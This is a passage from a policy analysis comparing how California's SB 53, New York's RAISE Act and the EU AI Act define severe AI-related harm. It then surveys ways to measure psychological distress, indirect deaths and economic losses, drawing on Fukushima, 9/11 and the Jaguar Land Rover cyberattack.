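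New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in procedure. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a large developer faces a penalty of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The Act also expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, an argument that would come up in a case with many indirect deaths.

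### The European Union's broader definitions

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU has no counterpart to the 50 people or the $1 billion. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact may come from the models' reach, or from negative effects, whether they have already happened or are "reasonably foreseeable", in any of five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The risk must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain".

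This definition does not distinguish between direct and secondary harm. Mass anxiety is plausibly an effect on public health, and a collapse of confidence in government is plausibly an effect on society. The main limit is the first requirement, that the danger be specific to the most advanced models. If any cheap model can produce a flood of forged notices, the danger does not meet that requirement, however much trust the notices destroy.

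The AI Act has a separate definition for harm that has already happened. A "serious incident" is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads "directly or indirectly" to any of four results. The table gives the AI Act's wording for each result and how long developers have to report it under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for complying with the Act.

| Result, in the AI Act's words | Time to report under the Code | Secondary harm that might fit |
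|---|---|---|
| "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | 10 days for a death, 15 for other harm | Road deaths and mental illness |
| "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | 2 days | Permanent failures in connected services |
| "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | 15 days | Discrimination in the response to an event |
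| "serious harm to property or the environment" | 15 days | Perhaps losses that follow from damaged property |

Serious mental harm to even one person counts under the reporting commitment in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. The commitment refers to serious harm to a person's health "(mental and/or physical)". In the water utility case, the first death would already require the developer to file a report, regardless of the 9,000 people in distress. But the report must describe the resulting harm, the people affected and the chain of events, so it would have to include the distress.

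The Code doesn't specify when mental harm becomes serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a test, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, not for general-purpose models. It counts a serious psychological disease as serious harm to health, and treats a disease as serious if it keeps a person from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning. Under that test, a resident who can't work or leave the house would count, but one who worries whenever the tap runs would not. A similar test could apply to California's "serious injury".

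The draft guidance also covers indirect causes, which it describes as "secondary effects". An incident counts as a cause if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred without it. This test would plainly cover someone who died fleeing a false alarm. In the Commission's own examples, a doctor relies on a faulty analysis of a scan, and a lender refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. Both involve one professional acting on one result, which is very different from a crowd reacting to a rumour.

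The European position on economic loss is narrower. Under the draft guidance, the "ripple effects" of property damage, including its impact on nearby areas and related operations, help determine whether the damage is serious, but they don't count without property damage. If ruined pumps left restaurants empty for a month, the lost business could make the damage to the pumps more serious, but it would not itself be property damage. Disruption of economic activity can also make an infrastructure failure serious, but the failure must be irreversible as well. Contaminated water or equipment that takes years to replace would meet that condition, but a utility outage fixed within a week would not.

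Loss of trust does not clearly fit any of the four results listed in the AI Act. The draft guidance quotes a definition of a serious AI incident from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that includes serious harm to "communities", but the Act's list does not use that word.

This is the AI Act's wording as of May 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes changes mainly to deadlines and supervisory powers. One change affects the systems that the draft guidance covers, because the high-risk rules will apply later than the original date of August 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026).

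### What the Code requires companies to assess

The Code turns the AI Act's broad definition into two lists. Appendix 1.1 repeats the five areas, from public health to society as a whole, and adds examples, including "public mental health", "economic security" and "democratic processes". These three correspond fairly well to psychosocial casualties, economic disruption and lost institutional trust, although "democratic processes" hardly covers trust in a water company.

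A company that signs the Code must draw on these examples when it lists the risks its model might pose. It then screens the list and fully analyses only the risks it judges to be systemic. Every signatory must assess the four risks named in Appendix 1.4 regardless of this screening.

| Risk in Appendix 1.4 | Core of the Code's wording | Nearest conduct in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "attacks or accidents" with such weapons or materials | Expert-level help with a weapon |
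| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Escaping control |
| Cyber offence | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | A cyberattack, but only without human supervision |
| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | None, apart from theft by deception |

The entry on manipulation is the largest difference from California. It covers models that target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" and mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect. The forged warnings in the water utility case could fall under it even if no system was hacked.

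Slow harms can also qualify more easily under the Code than under OpenAI's criteria. The Code treats rapid onset, chain reactions and difficulty of reversal as "contributing characteristics", which inform the company's judgment but are not required for every risk. A gradual loss of trust can therefore qualify as a systemic risk if it meets the essential requirements, including a link to the most advanced capabilities.

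The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, non-exhaustive list. This removes a source of doubt that affects company frameworks, where much can depend on that word.

### A broad scope with no common scale

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk it has identified. The company chooses the scale and may use a label such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that combines likelihood with impact, or a range of damage in euros.

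Two companies could therefore assess the same attack on a water utility and produce estimates that nobody can compare. One might report several billion euros of damage and leave out the 9,000 people in distress because their distress has no price. The other might call the attack "critical" because of those people. The Code calls for methods that are at least state of the art, but it doesn't specify which losses a severity estimate must include.

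The estimate may not affect the decision much. Measure 4.1 requires companies to set risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and allows them to add estimates of risk. Such tiers are compulsory for the four risks in Appendix 1.4. A company can thus describe the social damage from manipulation at length and then use a persuasion test to decide whether to release the model.

As a check on this, the Code requires each company to explain to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and to include a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, which is a much stronger consequence than anything in SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may comply with the AI Act by other means, and that the Commission's enforcement powers were due to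 begin in August 2026. The Commission could therefore press a company on why it left mental harm out of an estimate, but the Code sets no figure for the Commission to enforce.

### Provable harm and overlooked harm

California's approach is easier to enforce because officials can count deaths and put a price on damaged equipment. Companies can also know in advance roughly what the law covers. Broad terms invite disputes. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary written before the bill passed, objected that even "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" were vague. It warned that an employee facing dismissal could use such terms to get a court order against the company on very little evidence. A clause on public distress or damaged trust would give that employee much broader grounds for seeking one.

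But a numerical threshold is easy to apply only after the harm has happened. The Institute for Law & AI calls catastrophic risk a "difficult-to-calculate bar" and worries that it will deter people from reporting. An engineer who finds a flaw in a model can't tell whether it would kill 49 people or 51. The Institute adds that New York's existing whistleblower protections cover significant harm to even a single person. Leaving out secondary harm does little to make the threshold easier to apply in advance, because the number of direct deaths is already very uncertain.

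The Code can also be criticised for the opposite reason, that it requires too little. Its scope is broad, but public mental health and economic security are only examples that a company must consider, and the company decides through its own screening whether to analyse them further. Advocates for people with mental illness could fairly ask why companies must analyse manipulation but not the illness it may cause. The Code's drafters could answer that a long compulsory list would leave less attention for each risk, and that manipulation is a specific ability that companies can test. However, the Code also includes a precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, which is a reason not to drop a harm simply because it is hard to measure.

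A definition of severe harm can be both broad and provable to some extent. Most of the uncertainty in SB 53 about secondary harm comes from terms that legislators left undefined, and defining them would make the law clearer whether or not the definitions covered such harm. Legislators could specify whether a serious injury includes a diagnosed mental illness that prevents normal daily life. They could also include income lost through interruption, perhaps with a higher threshold than the one for property damage. Lost trust would be much harder to define this way because it has no agreed unit.

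California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. All three concern which models and companies the law covers, and SB 53 schedules no review of its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office has a wider remit. From 2028, its annual report must include any updates it recommends to the RAISE Act, which could cover the kinds of harm that count.

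## Measuring psychological injury and indirect deaths

A law that treated disabling mental illness as serious injury would still need an estimate of how many people a disaster would make ill. That estimate depends partly on timing, because a survey in the first week would find far more distress than one a year later. *Informing the Framework* (NEMA, 2024), an evidence review from Australia's emergency management agency, reports that short-term distress is common after a disaster and most people recover, but a significant minority develop severe and lasting problems.

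### Five ways to count distress

Hospitals can count the people who seek care. This count is quick to collect and helps managers plan staff and beds. But it treats a parent who needs ten minutes of reassurance the same as a patient who needs a year of treatment, and it misses anyone who suffers at home without seeking care.

Counting only diagnosed cases is a stricter measure of psychological injury. Clinicians diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, for instance, only if symptoms last more than a month, so the count excludes a fright that passes in two days. It also misses people who can barely function but never see a clinician.

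Health economists use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, to measure illness and death on one scale. They multiply each year lived in poor health by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the result to the years of life lost to early death. Brief fear adds almost nothing to the total because the calculation depends on how long a condition lasts.

In *Fear Assessment*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2004) proposes that regulators predict how many "fear-days" a hazard will cause, as they already predict days of headache or coughing, and multiply the total by a standard dollar amount. They would set that amount by asking people in interviews what they would pay to avoid one such day.

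Surveys of life satisfaction ask people to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10. To estimate the harm from an event, an analyst multiplies the average fall in ratings by the number of people affected and by how long the fall lasts. This captures suffering that clinics don't record, but it also captures grief, lost income and ruined homes, which a severity threshold may already count elsewhere. It also requires a comparison, either with a survey from before the event or with a similar population that the event didn't affect.

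To compare these units, suppose the hypothetical attack on the water utility frightens a million residents for two days, and the 9,000 people with lasting distress are ill for a year. The DALY weight and the drops in life satisfaction below are illustrative assumptions.

| Unit | A million people afraid for two days | 9,000 people ill for a year |
|---|---|---|
| People seeking care | Unpredictable, perhaps thousands | Only those who ask for help |
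| Diagnosed cases | 0 | Up to 9,000 |
| DALYs, at a weight of 0.2 for illness | 0, since passing fear is not a disorder | 1,800 |
| Fear-days | 2 million | 3.3 million |
| Life satisfaction, in points × years | About 5,500, if ratings fall by 1 point | 18,000, if ratings fall by 2 points |

Fear-days give brief fear the most weight. If the million residents were afraid for four days instead of two, they would outweigh the people who were ill all year. This happens because a single standard price values a day of mild worry the same as a day when someone can't leave the house. Regulators could set a higher price for worse days, but they would need to know how bad each day was.

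Diagnosed cases and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) suit a severity threshold better because they largely exclude the short-lived alarm that follows almost any large event. A count of diagnosed people is simpler to write into law than DALYs, which require a weight for each condition. A legislator could combine the European Commission's test of impaired daily functioning with a minimum duration.

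Monetary values that officials already use assign mental illness a low cost. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) values a statistical life at $12.5 million in its *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023). According to Cal OES's *How are mental health treatment costs and productivity losses calculated?*, an older version of FEMA's cost-benefit software adds $2,443 in mental health treatment for each member of an affected household and $8,736 in lost productivity for each wage earner. Treatment for 10,000 residents would cost about $24 million, roughly the value of two deaths. These figures cover treatment and lost productivity but not the suffering itself.

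### The US government's distress formula

In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carried out the country's first national assessment to compare natural disasters, accidents and attacks quantitatively, and it estimated the psychological harm for each. The assessment is the risk basis for FEMA's doctrine and planning assumptions, according to the technical lead of the 2015 update, who complained in *SNRA FAQ* (2019) that DHS had "buried" it for seven years.

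DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), the unclassified record of that work, gives the formula:

Significantly distressed people = event familiarity factor × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × displaced people)

Each death therefore counts as five distressed people, each injury or illness as one, and every two displaced people (those forced to leave home for at least two days) as one. The familiarity factor ranges from 1.0 for familiar events, such as floods, to 1.3 for unfamiliar or dreaded ones, such as a chemical attack. A result above 1 million counts as high distress, 50,000 to 1 million as moderate, and anything below 50,000 as low.

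The outside researchers who proposed the formula wanted to measure distress that impairs daily life, whether or not it fits a diagnosis. They left out mild distress and the fear that nearly everyone feels as a disaster strikes. They knew from research that a disaster's scale and severity matter more for mental health than its type, so they estimated distress from losses that DHS was already counting. They gave bereavement the most weight, then injury, then displacement.

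They also estimated that four out of five significantly distressed people recover. That leaves one person with serious and prolonged distress for each death, one for every five injuries and one for every ten people displaced. With good preparation, the share who don't recover might fall from 20% to between 5% and 10%.

If 20,000 residents leave home for at least two days in the water utility example, the formula counts 110 distressed people for the 22 deaths, 30 for the 30 injuries, and 10,000 for the displaced residents. DHS gave cyberattacks on physical infrastructure a factor of 1.0, so the total is 10,140. The table shows how much this total depends on the assumption about displacement.

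| Residents who leave home for two days or more | Significantly distressed | Prolonged distress, at one in five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 28 |
| 20,000 | 10,140 | 2,028 |
| 90,000 | 45,140 | 9,028 |

The formula would produce the 9,000 cases of lasting distress in the invented example only if about 90,000 people had to leave home. DHS would still class that much distress as low. That label made sense for comparing national catastrophes, but it would mislead anyone who used it with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

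Assuming 20,000 displaced people is already generous compared with DHS's best estimate for a cyberattack on infrastructure, which was 400, based on a power failure at a military base. About 950 people had to leave Kashechewan, Ontario, when bacteria contaminated the water. Forged evacuation orders could displace far more people than equipment failure, but DHS's data contain no such case.

DHS never calculated a distress score for cyberattacks, because it had too little information on deaths, injuries and displacement. The familiarity factor is also questionable, because it is the same for a hacked water system as for a flood. DHS's experts generally considered intentional disasters more distressing than others. Raising the factor to its maximum of 1.3 would increase the result from 10,140 to 13,182, so it affects the result much less than the number of people who leave home.

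### Frightened people who stay at home

A formula based on casualties can partly account for an event that frightens many people and injures few, because it counts people who flee as displaced. DHS based its lowest estimate for a nuclear accident on Three Mile Island, with no deaths, no illnesses and 76,000 people displaced. From these figures, the formula gives about 42,000 distressed people. Most of those displaced left by choice, and *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft of the update, confirms that voluntary flight counts the same as an ordered evacuation.

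The formula doesn't count people who are terrified in their own homes. For attacks with guns and similar weapons, *Armed Assault* (2015), another part of the update, gives a best estimate of 21 deaths, 6 injuries and nobody displaced. With the factor of 1.1 that DHS assigned to such attacks, the formula yields about 122 distressed people, even if a whole city stays indoors for a week. It would yield zero for a forged notice that made half a million people afraid of their tap water but hurt and displaced no one.

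The formula also overcounts. Its best estimate for a flu pandemic is 78 million distressed people, mostly because it adds one for everyone who falls ill. Many of those people would recover within days and have no lasting distress.

When DHS chose which events to assess, it set minimum levels of harm for most of them. Accidental food contamination, for example, had to put at least 100 people in hospital. But any successful terrorist release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon qualified as a national-level event, even if it hurt nobody. DHS explained that an event's psychological impact could give it national importance despite few casualties and little economic loss. An AI framework could likewise name certain events as severe in advance, though this would only cover events that its writers had thought of.

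DHS urged "extreme caution" with the formula's results. It had no time to test the weights or the form of the equation, which leaves out lost homes and jobs and treats a three-day evacuation like the permanent loss of a house. DHS also cautions that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts greatly overestimated how many New Yorkers would suffer lasting emotional distress. Some therapists then used methods that later proved harmful to some of the people they treated.

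That mistake matters for AI thresholds because developers must forecast harm before they release a model. A forecast of 9,000 cases deserves much less confidence than a count of 9,000 patients a year later. Developers could reasonably publish a range and say what share of distressed people they expect to recover.

### Deaths from evacuation after Fukushima

Indirect deaths are hard to measure because someone must decide what caused them, even though nobody disputes the deaths themselves. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan provides unusually good evidence, because many people died after leaving an area where the radiation posed little danger to them. Public radiation doses were generally low and very unlikely to cause physical illness, according to *Comparative risk assessment of non-communicable diseases by evacuation scenario*. Yet *Implications of the evacuation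 of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after evacuation, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia.

In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013) studied 715 people who had lived in five nursing homes in Minamisoma. The homes were outside the compulsory evacuation zone, but all five evacuated their residents, partly from fear of radiation and partly because food, fuel and medicine were running out. The death rate rose from about 15 per 100 person-years before the disaster to 40 after it, a 2.7-fold increase (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.5). Of the 328 people living in the homes on the day of the earthquake, 75 died during the study, compared with about 28 expected at the earlier rate.

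The 47 or so extra deaths can't all be blamed on the evacuation. An earthquake and a tsunami had just struck the same city, and Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group of residents who stayed. Results also varied widely between homes. The one home with its own medical service also had government support and moved its residents only once, and its death rate didn't rise.

Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than ...*, compared three of the Minamisoma homes with two in the neighbouring city of Soma that didn't evacuate. In the first 90 days, the death rate among residents rose about eightfold in the evacuated homes and about two and a half times in the Soma homes. The disaster was therefore deadly even for frail people who weren't moved, and counting every extra death in Minamisoma as an evacuation death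 would overstate the harm the evacuation caused.

Murakami and colleagues then measured the loss in days of life expectancy. The 191 residents lost about 11,000 days in total, or 58 each, because of the hurried evacuation. If residents and staff had stayed and received 100 millisieverts of radiation, the top of the international reference range for emergencies, together they would have lost about 5,800 days. If they had waited three months until other homes were ready to receive them, they would have lost about 27 days from radiation.

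The Fukushima evacuation looks like a disaster in its own right when measured in deaths, but it would look minor in DALYs. A threshold of 50 deaths counts a 90-year-old resident and a 30-year-old driver equally. In life-years, the total loss at the three homes was about 30, less than the driver alone would lose. Legislators still have good reason to count lives equally, because few people would accept a law that discounted the deaths of the old.

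Official counts of indirect deaths can also be unreliable. Japanese law defines a "disaster-related death" as one that results when the physical toll of evacuation worsens an injury or illness, and a local committee must certify it. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* reports that this category is legal rather than medical. Families have to apply, committees lack uniform standards, and some deaths have been certified without any medical evaluation.

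*Examining the Indirect Death Surveillance System of The Great East Japan Earthquake* estimated 4,657 indirect deaths in three prefectures from population data, 23% more than the 3,784 in official reports. In Iwate prefecture, the estimate was nearly three times the official number. The model's results also suggested that some towns had certified too many deaths as indirect. An error of this size hardly matters for a threshold of thousands of deaths. But the water utility case reaches 52 deaths and serious injuries only if all ten road deaths count, so rejecting three of them would change the result.

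Road deaths are especially hard to trace to fear. Many researchers have tried to estimate how many more Americans died in crashes after September 2001 because they drove instead of flying. Police reports don't record whether a driver was avoiding a plane, so the estimate depends on how much people would otherwise have driven and how many crashes there would have been in a normal autumn. Researchers disagree about both. Ten deaths on the roads out of one region in the two days after a false evacuation order would be easier to attribute to a cause than a small national rise over a year.

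Evacuation can also harm people who survive it. The NRC, the US nuclear safety regulator, published a meta-analysis of 82 papers on different kinds of disaster. It found that displacement was associated with an increase in every negative health effect studied. This gives some support for including displaced people in DHS's formula, though not for any particular weight. It also suggests that a developer can use expected displacement as an early sign of illness, since displacement is often easier to predict.

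### Whether unfounded fear should count

At Fukushima, fear of radiation contributed to an evacuation that did more harm than the radiation would have. Some people would leave such harm out of a severity threshold because they think the public overreacted. Adler argues for counting fear, starting from the view that regulators should care about everything that makes people's lives go well or badly. A month of dread is bad for the person who feels it, whatever the true risk.

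In the same article, Adler argues that popularly perceived risk shouldn't determine regulation. Regulators would count fear as one cost among many and would still use scientific estimates for deaths and injuries. If people were terrified of a harmless chemical, the regulator would record some fear but no deaths, and would ban the chemical only if the benefits of a ban exceeded its costs.

An objection to counting fear as a harm is that it rewards overreaction. *If Misfearing Is the Problem, Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Solution?* (Sunstein, 2013) uses "misfearing" to mean fear that is out of line with the danger. If misfearing raises a severity score, newspapers, campaigners and rival companies can make a technology look more dangerous by frightening people about it. Officials might also spend money on a dreaded hazard when the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere and honest information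 would have calmed people for less.

This objection is stronger against severity thresholds than against the regulations Adler had in mind. A little extra fear adds only a little cost to a cost-benefit analysis, where other costs can outweigh it, but it can push the total harm over a threshold and trigger the full set of precautions.

But fear can exceed the danger without being an overreaction. Residents who receive a convincing official order to evacuate are right to leave, even if the order is forged and the roads are more dangerous than staying. The person or model that sent the order caused their fear to exceed the danger. Excluding unfounded fear from the count would excuse forged warnings in particular, because they work by making people afraid of a danger that doesn't exist.

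The deaths and the lasting illness should therefore count whether or not the fear behind them was justified. A nursing home resident's death on an unnecessary journey is as serious a harm as a death from radiation. The objection is stronger for brief fear, which is easy to stir up, hard to verify and common after events that do little other harm. Requiring impairment that lasts for months would exclude most brief fear and make it much harder for a scare campaign to raise the score.

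FEMA used a blunter rule in its cost-benefit software. As Cal OES explains, mental health benefits counted towards a flood-protection project only if the project's other benefits covered at least 75% of its cost. FEMA feared that projects could otherwise qualify on social benefits alone, although the programme was meant to prevent property damage. A similar rule for AI would prevent an otherwise minor event from being classed as severe because of public alarm. It would also exclude an attack that left thousands of people too ill to work without damaging property.

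## Measuring economic disruption beyond property damage

In August 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), an independent British body that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost UK organisations £1.9 billion (about $2.55 billion). Nearly all of it was lost manufacturing output. If an AI model had carried out the same attack by itself, the harm would have been well above a $1 billion threshold that included lost output, but probably well below one that included only damaged or lost property.

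"Economic damage" can refer to at least six layers of loss, and some of them overlap.

| Layer | Example | Is it a loss to society? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed property | A ruined pump | Yes |
| Interrupted production | A factory stands idle | Yes, less any output made up later |
| Supply-chain losses | A parts maker has no orders | Yes, if measured as income rather than sales |
| Avoidance | Shoppers stay away from a safe town | Partly, because some spending moves elsewhere |
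| Response costs | Engineers rebuild a computer network | Yes |
| Falling share prices | Investors expect lower profits | Mostly a repeat of the lost profits |

### Transfers and double counting

A transfer moves money from one party to another without reducing the total. Diners who avoid a town out of fear, for example, may eat in the next town instead. The first town and its restaurant owners lose income, but most of that loss disappears in a national total because restaurants elsewhere gain it. A severity threshold therefore needs to specify whose losses count.

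Fines are transfers too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*, the centre excludes fines, legal liability and apology payments, partly because nobody knows their size soon after an attack and partly because they often just shift costs. It includes extortion payments and stolen funds, which are also transfers, but few people would want to subtract a thief's gain from the victim's loss.

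Falling share prices, which California's law excludes, mostly reflect the same lost profits. If an attack wipes out $50 million of next year's profit and the company's market value falls by the same amount, adding the two would count a $50 million loss as $100 million.

Property losses can also be counted twice, because the price of a machine reflects the income it will earn. An analyst can add the cost of a new pump to the income lost while the utility waits for it. But adding the income that the old pump would have earned over its whole life would count the pump twice.

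Sales figures also overlap. If a restaurant loses a $30 sale and therefore orders $10 less from its wholesaler, their lost sales add up to $40, although the customer spent only $30 less. Economists avoid this double counting by summing value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for supplies. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added in an economy.

### How models estimate lost output

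An input-output model starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of output. An analyst enters a disruption as a fall in sales, say $100 million at a region's hotels. The hotels then buy less from laundries and food wholesalers, which buy less from their own suppliers. Economists call these "indirect" losses. Workers at all these firms also earn less and spend less in local shops, which causes "induced" losses.

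If each lost dollar removes another 50 cents of local spending in the next round, an initial loss of $100 million grows to $200 million (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). The multiplier is 1/(1 − c), or 2 in this example, where c is the share of each dollar that people and firms spend again locally. For many industries at once, the formula is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d lists the initial falls in demand, A is the table of purchases, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), and x lists the total falls in output.

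LAEDC (2025), an economic development organisation in Los Angeles, reported indirect and induced losses of this kind after the Palisades and Eaton wildfires. It estimated that business interruption would reduce Los Angeles County's output by $4.6 billion to $8.9 billion over five years. It also reported losses of $1.9 billion to $3.7 billion in labour income and $0.73 billion to $1.41 billion in taxes. The income and tax losses overlap with the output loss, because businesses pay wages and many taxes out of the value of what they produce.

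Simple input-output models assume that nobody adapts. If a hotel closes, its guests don't book another one, and the laundry that serves it doesn't look for other customers. Computable general-equilibrium (CGE) models relax this assumption by including prices. The analyst first describes a normal economy in which firms minimise costs, households buy what they prefer within their incomes, and prices balance supply and demand. The analyst then reduces what the affected firms can produce and solves for the new prices, wages and output. Wages may fall, leading other employers to hire some of the idle workers, and buyers switch away from goods that have become expensive. Werling and Horst's model of the September 2001 attacks, in *The Economic Impacts of 9/11*, allowed price changes to move spending from air travel to car travel.

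Input-output models tend to exaggerate losses that last for months, because people have time to adapt. CGE models can understate losses in the first week, when a factory can't find a new supplier at any price.

### A simulated dirty bomb in Los Angeles

Giesecke, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events*, used a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model of 436 industries to separate physical losses from the effects of fear. They simulated an attack on the financial district of Los Angeles with a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. In the scenario, the bomb kills 180 people and seriously injures 270, and officials close the district for 30 days. The researchers set property damage at zero because it would be negligible compared with the other losses.

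The closed district normally produces about $16.8 billion of output a year, so closing it for 30 days cost $1.4 billion. Deaths and injuries cost another $26 million in lost labour. Only $7.5 million of that was for deaths, because the researchers counted one year's wages for each worker killed and put no value on the lives lost. This method suits a threshold that counts deaths separately, because it avoids counting the value of a life twice, but it would be a callous way to measure the attack as a whole.

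The researchers then made three assumptions about fear, based on earlier studies of pollution, disease and dangerous jobs:

- Workers would want 0.25% more pay to work in the district.
- Buyers outside the county would pay 25% less for its food, tourism and some other services.
- Investors would want a return about 20% higher than before to put money into the district.

Giesecke and colleagues derived the last figure from property prices. Studies of disease outbreaks and hazardous waste sites had found price falls of between 0% and 36%, and they chose 15%. They assumed that assets were worth 1.25 times their replacement cost before the attack, so a 15% fall lowered that ratio by 0.19. They multiplied this by 0.13, a factor that combines the discount rate with depreciation, to get a 2.4 percentage point increase in the return, about a fifth of the normal 12%.

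| Cause of the loss | Period | Lost county GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | Year of the attack | $1.87 billion |
| Deaths and injuries | Year of the attack | $27 million |
| Behaviour | Year of the attack | $35 million |
| Behaviour | A typical later year | $3.0 billion |
| Behaviour | Ten years in total | $15.35 billion |

Over ten years, behavioural effects caused losses about eight times as large as those from interruption, deaths and injuries combined. Almost none of the behavioural losses came in the first year, because a region can only lose its buildings and workers gradually. A threshold that counted only first-year losses would therefore miss nearly all of the behavioural effect.

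The model's multiplier for business interruption was 1.34, while the researchers put a typical input-output multiplier at around 2.0. Using an input-output model instead could therefore raise the estimate by about half, even without counting the effects of fear.

Burns, in *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, describes an economic model that used survey answers. A nationwide panel read about either a dirty bomb that killed 180 people or an earthquake that killed 195. In both scenarios, officials declared the area safe after 30 days. The bomb made people much more reluctant than the earthquake did to visit Los Angeles or do business there. When the model included the survey answers, changes in behaviour cost about $15 for every dollar lost to business interruption, deaths and injuries.

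These ratios are good evidence that fear can cost more than physical disruption, but they are a poor basis for a fixed multiplier. In the 2010 study, $2.9 billion of the $3.0 billion annual loss came from the assumption about investors, which was based on a rough midpoint of a range that included zero. The researchers also used an illustrative ten-year path, in which the loss peaked in the fifth year and disappeared by the tenth.

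The study also covered only one county. Investors who avoid downtown Los Angeles probably put some of their money into other cities, and workers who leave the county produce something elsewhere. Part of the $15.35 billion is therefore a transfer to other places, and a model of a single region can't show how much.

GDP can also understate harm because it counts clean-up work as output. Giesecke and colleagues note that a clean-up paid for by borrowing or federal money would stimulate the local economy in the short run. The cleaners' wages would partly offset the damage in a GDP total, even though the cleaners could have done more useful work without the bombing. An analyst measuring severity should therefore add response costs to the loss.

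### Relocation and fear of flying after September 2001

After the September 2001 attacks, direct business interruption around the World Trade Center could have cost $43 billion of GDP, but it cost only $12 billion because 95% of the area's more than 1,100 businesses found new premises fairly quickly (Rose and Blomberg 2011, *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks*). *The Cost of 9/11* (Rose 2011) attributes this partly to spare office space in New York and New Jersey. Relocation prevented 72% of the direct loss, which is a good reason not to treat everything an attack interrupts as lost.

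| Layer | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Property damage | $22.7 billion |
| Direct interruption, after relocation | $12 billion |
| Indirect effects of that interruption | $14 billion |
| Less flying and tourism, direct | $50 billion |
| Less flying and tourism, indirect | $60 billion |

Avoidance of air travel lasted nearly two years and made up more than 80% of the lost GDP. The four GDP figures in the table add up to $136 billion, but Rose and Blomberg's summary of the same research gives a total of $109 billion. The proportions are therefore more useful than the exact amounts, and avoidance was clearly the largest part of the loss.

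The estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without the attacks. Airlines were already losing passengers in a recession, and the $110 billion figure for air travel and tourism accounts for that earlier decline. Giesecke and colleagues report that a different team, using an input-output model, put the loss from reduced flying at about $240 billion of GDP, or nearly $400 billion of gross output. Those last two figures differ only because GDP measures value added, while gross output measures sales.

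One team in the wider project published a range for the total loss from the September 11 attacks. It ran from zero, if the recession caused every national and New York loss, to $549 billion, if the attacks caused them all. Developers who forecast the economic harm from an AI incident would have the same trouble separating its losses from those of a downturn if the two coincided.

Response costs can also grow almost without limit. Rose questions whether a New York Times estimate that the attacks cost $3.3 trillion should include later wars and security budgets. Some of that spending aimed to prevent future attacks, and some would have happened anyway. Earlier that year, Rose and Blomberg had suggested counting preventive measures as a cost of the event that prompted them. The narrower approach is better for a severity threshold, because emergency repairs and clean-up follow fairly directly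 from an event, while the cost of a war depends on political decisions that no developer could predict from a model's abilities.

### What the Jaguar Land Rover estimate includes

The Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate for JLR is closer to what an AI threshold would need, because it concerns a cyberattack and came out within two months. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the centre used six measures of cost. The estimate covered interruption at JLR and its suppliers, the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding JLR's computer systems, and losses at dealerships.

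JLR's British factories lost production of nearly 5,000 vehicles a week while they were shut. The centre valued each week's loss at £108 million, or roughly £21,600 per vehicle. This is less than the price of a vehicle because the centre counted only lost profit and fixed costs, such as rent, that continue when a factory is idle. Since the figure leaves out the cost of parts that JLR didn't buy, the centre could add the suppliers' losses without counting those parts twice.

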